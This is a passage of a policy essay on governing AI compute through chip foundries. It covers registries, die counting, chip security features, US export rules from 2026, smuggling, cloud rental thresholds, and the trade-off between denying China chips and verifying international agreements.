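Refusal is the easiest of these to enforce and the crudest. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing out of compute governance, but the November 2026 foundry rule also covers Chinese designers' phone and television processors. Refusal also produces little information. A designer that TSMC turns away can go to Samsung under another name, and Samsung will not recognize the design, because foundries keep customers' layouts secret. A government could solve this by keeping its own record of refused designs.

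Checking customers' identities gives a government more information, but a foundry needs the same corporate records a bank would use to find the hidden owner of a shell company. Sophgo was not on any restricted list when it placed its orders, so a correct name on the form would not have stopped them.

### Counting dies for a registry

Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of an AI chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that foundries report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body, which would conduct regular and surprise audits. Governments could then refuse licenses to exporters whose reports looked suspicious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds inspectors, cameras and employee interviews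 to check that a factory has the capacity it claims and makes nothing in secret.

A die count is less simple than it sounds. Suppose a foundry makes 10,000 wafers with 80 large dies each, and 75% of the dies work. Each processor needs two dies, and 80% of the processors survive packaging:

10,000 × 80 × 0.75 = 600,000 working dies

600,000 ÷ 2 × 0.80 = 240,000 processors

If the foundry reports that only 70% of its dies work, 40,000 good ones go unrecorded, enough for another 16,000 processors. An inspector would need to know the true yield, one of a foundry's most closely guarded secrets, or count the defective dies and watch them being destroyed. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has a similar safeguard for finished chips. It treats broken and surplus AI chips as working ones until an oversight body has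 certified their destruction.

Sastry and colleagues consider large-scale cheating unlikely. They think it would be very hard to build a secret factory for unregistered "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. To catch a registered factory that underreports, they suggest putting instruments on its machines or comparing the materials it buys with its output. This is reasonable for a foundry whose government cooperates. But if China stayed out of the registry, all of SMIC's AI chips would be unregistered, and SMIC could make them openly.

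The closest thing to a registry today is the quarterly report foundries send BIS about authorized designers. These reports leave out most of the world's new AI computing power because Nvidia and AMD are classed as approved designers instead. A registry meant to show who could train a dangerous model would have to cover Nvidia first.

A complete registry might have exposed the Sophgo diversion, because it would have recorded the company's sales as well as its orders. But someone would have had to compare the two, and Sophgo could have reported sales to invented buyers.

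### Security features in the design

A registry needs a way to tell chips apart. A plain serial number is easy to copy, so Sastry and colleagues mention physically unclonable functions, circuits that turn tiny accidental differences between chips into a fingerprint. They say it is an open question how to add an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. They also discuss features that would limit how many chips can work together, or require several parties to consent before a large training run starts.

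*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose requirements would be introduced in stages. Members would begin with unique chip identifiers and a registry, then add a documented chain of custody with random audits, and only after that require hardware features such as location verification.

A government could forbid foundries to make AI processors that lack an approved circuit block. A foundry already checks every layout against its design rules, so it could confirm that the block is there. But it could not tell whether the designer's software would use the block or bypass it, so someone would still have to test finished chips.

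No rule requires this. The closest proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress. The March 2026 text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Much of this needs cooperation from the designer but not from the foundry. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the deadlines are too long and that owners could prepare for "periodic" audits, since they could be announced in advance.

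The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said Nvidia representatives told him privately the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Congress was considering the bill as part of its annual defense legislation, with a final text due in December 2026.

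### Reserving capacity for American customers

In January 2026 BIS made foundry capacity itself a condition of an export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for exports to China with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The applicant has to meet several conditions, including these:

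- The exports will not delay any American customer's order for the applicant's advanced chips.
- Foundries will not divert capacity to these exports that they would otherwise use for similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States.
- Total exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
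- An independent American laboratory will test a sample of the chips in the United States before export.
- The applicant will name any remote users from China and seven other countries, and the buyer will screen them.

The limit on exports to China is half of the product's cumulative US sales, counted from its first commercial shipment in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China, even if those customers had since stopped buying the chip.

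The condition on foundry capacity is much harder to check. Nvidia has to certify what a foundry would otherwise have made, and for whom, but neither Nvidia nor TSMC can fully answer that. Nvidia doesn't know how much capacity AMD or Apple would take if it ordered fewer H200s, and TSMC doesn't know which of the finished chips will end up in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 on a process in its 5/4 nm family, and those lines were fully booked in mid-2026, so on a strict reading of the condition, almost any new H200 wafer for China displaces another order. An exporter could reply that it is selling existing stock, or that the displaced order would have gone to a customer outside the United States.

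BIS said it would routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It could ask TSMC for production records, but the rule does not require foundries to report.

The laboratory test is easier to enforce. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, while shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States to qualify, and the laboratory there can measure the chip instead of relying on a data sheet. A foundry cannot check unpackaged dies this way.

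The rule allocates capacity by nationality to keep American supply ahead of Chinese supply. The allocation does not depend on what customers in either country do with the chips, apart from military and other prohibited uses. Sastry and colleagues' broader idea of allocation includes steering computing power toward defensive and publicly useful AI. A similar certificate could serve that aim, but it would still be hard to prove what a foundry would otherwise have made.

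### Smuggled chips

Foundry control ends when a lawful chip leaves for a lawful customer, and TSMC sees none of the sales that follow. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to infer it from the schemes that investigators have found. Jacob Feldgoise, whom Tavenner interviewed, explains that a processor may pass from its designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and that each sale is an opportunity for diversion.

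Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined how regulators could find such chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* favors a system in which a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

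Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer unless another device can answer in its place.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the signals did. They still recommend inspections to follow up leads. They warn that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. They expect the checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but not to end smuggling.

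### Rented chips

A Chinese company can use chips without bringing them to China by renting time over the internet on processors in Malaysia or Japan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this a path of least resistance for companies that cannot import the hardware. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to American export rules (the EAR), as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

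The rule of November 19, 2026, closes part of the gap. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centers count together, and a later change of use can also require a license.

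The H200's TPP is about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, or 2,400 of the older A100s. How much that limits a developer depends on the model:

training time = operations needed ÷ (TPP ÷ bit length × 10¹² × share of peak speed)

Hardware with 12 million TPP performs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 16 bits and 40% of peak speed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

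| Training run | Time at 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | About 10½ years |
| 10²³ operations | About 4 days |

The threshold is therefore low enough to keep a tenant from training a leading general model in one place, but it does almost nothing to restrict small specialized models. It also allows tenants to run existing models. A tenant that rented 700 H200s from each of several unconnected data centers would have trouble training one large model across them, but could easily run a separate copy of an existing model in each.

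Under the rule, BIS still regulates the export or transfer of chips to the data center, and Wiley notes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed it on January 12, 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy supports the aim, but its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* finds the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. The American Action Forum, a think tank, warns that this bill and a related one would probably also limit AI development in the United States.

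No measure at the foundry could control who uses the processors in a data center if those processors came from an approved designer and went to a lawful buyer. Only the data center's operator knows who is using them.

### Chips already in use

A foundry rule affects new chips, but existing ones keep working for years. The draft treaty of 2025 would therefore require governments to locate and inventory their clusters of AI chips and consolidate them in monitored facilities within 120 days, and to give 14 days' notice before moving any. These steps depend on access to data centers, and a foundry's past sales records could only help inspectors estimate what they should find.

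Rapid growth makes this problem smaller over time. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year and foundries begin registering every new chip today. If no old chips retire, then after n years:

registered share = 1 − 1 ÷ 2ⁿ

The registry would cover half the stock of chips after one year and seven-eighths after three. Coverage would grow more slowly in a slower market, and the unregistered chips would still be enough for some dangerous uses.

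BIS is using access to future chips to influence existing data centers. Operators that were already providing computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions", in the words Morrison Foerster quotes. An operator that wants the next generation of processors has good reason to comply. The firm calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past arrangements contestable, so operators may challenge them. The threat would also have little effect on an operator that doesn't plan to buy more American chips.

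### Better algorithms and Chinese foundries

Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from fewer operations. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a quarter as many in two years. Any fixed threshold would then let through more capable models each year, which is why Sastry and colleagues recommend revisiting thresholds regularly. Companies with the most chips also benefit from better algorithms, so denying a rival chips can preserve a lead, but it cannot keep a given capability out of the rival's reach forever.

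The computing power of chips from Chinese foundries is similarly small in relative terms but large in absolute terms. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the American rules underestimated how far a developer can get by using large numbers of weaker chips, even very inefficiently. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is only about 4% of Nvidia's, but that is still equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. A cluster with a tenth of that capacity, running at 40% of peak speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days, though Huawei's software and networks would probably make it slower.

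Although 4% is a comfortable margin for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, knowing about every training run of that size requires accounting for SMIC's customers.

### Denying a rival or verifying shared rules

This difference reflects a disagreement over the purpose of compute governance. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* described the October 2022 controls as an attempt to "strangle" China's AI and supercomputing industries. Since then, foundry control has been used mainly to deny China high-end chips, although the H200 policy departs from that approach. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes that policy for giving China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and for creating ambiguity that makes enforcement harder.

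Several proposals from 2025 would use the same supply chain to verify limits that countries have agreed on. Foundries would provide evidence that all members could trust, and American designers would have to submit to the same chip count as Chinese ones. The Secure Chips Agreement combines verification with export denial. Its members may not use their most advanced chips for excessively risky training runs, and countries that stay out lose access to those chips as a penalty for refusing the safety rules.

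Using foundry access against China now may make such an agreement harder to reach later. Sastry and colleagues list increased geopolitical tension and stronger incentives for domestic chipmaking among the drawbacks of denying access. Each designer that moves from TSMC to SMIC also shifts production from factories that international inspectors might plausibly enter to ones they could enter only with Beijing's permission. Location checks on chips could support a treaty, but they look like espionage when only one side controls them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 processor and cited American calls for tracking features.

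Supporters of denial can answer that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, that a smaller Chinese industry leaves less to inspect, and that the United States cannot offer access to TSMC in a negotiation unless it has first taken that access away. The last point is a good one, but it will weaken if SMIC catches up, because renewed access will then be worth less to Chinese designers. Beijing would also have to trust Washington to keep its side of the bargain, despite several changes in American chip policy within a few years.

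Shared export controls, under which an international authority would license AI chips, could fail even if both sides agreed to them in good faith. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that it seems difficult to protect such agreements against a country that later decides to break them. A country could fill its data centers during a period of open access, then leave the agreement and keep the chips. Inspectors might detect the breach, but the foundries could only withhold the next generation of chips.

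The most important factories are in Taiwan, which few governments recognize as a state and which China claims as its territory. A treaty body would need an arrangement for inspecting TSMC that Beijing, Taipei and Washington could all tolerate. There is a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan, a non-member, under an arrangement that involves the United States.

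Denial leaves verification possible but removes some of what it would need. A measure does the least damage when it produces records that a later agreement could use, such as die counts and tested identifiers, and the most when it pushes ordinary chips into factories that outsiders cannot inspect. By that standard, the January 2026 policy of testing chips before export does less harm than the November rule's license requirement for phone and television processors, unless BIS grants those licenses quickly.
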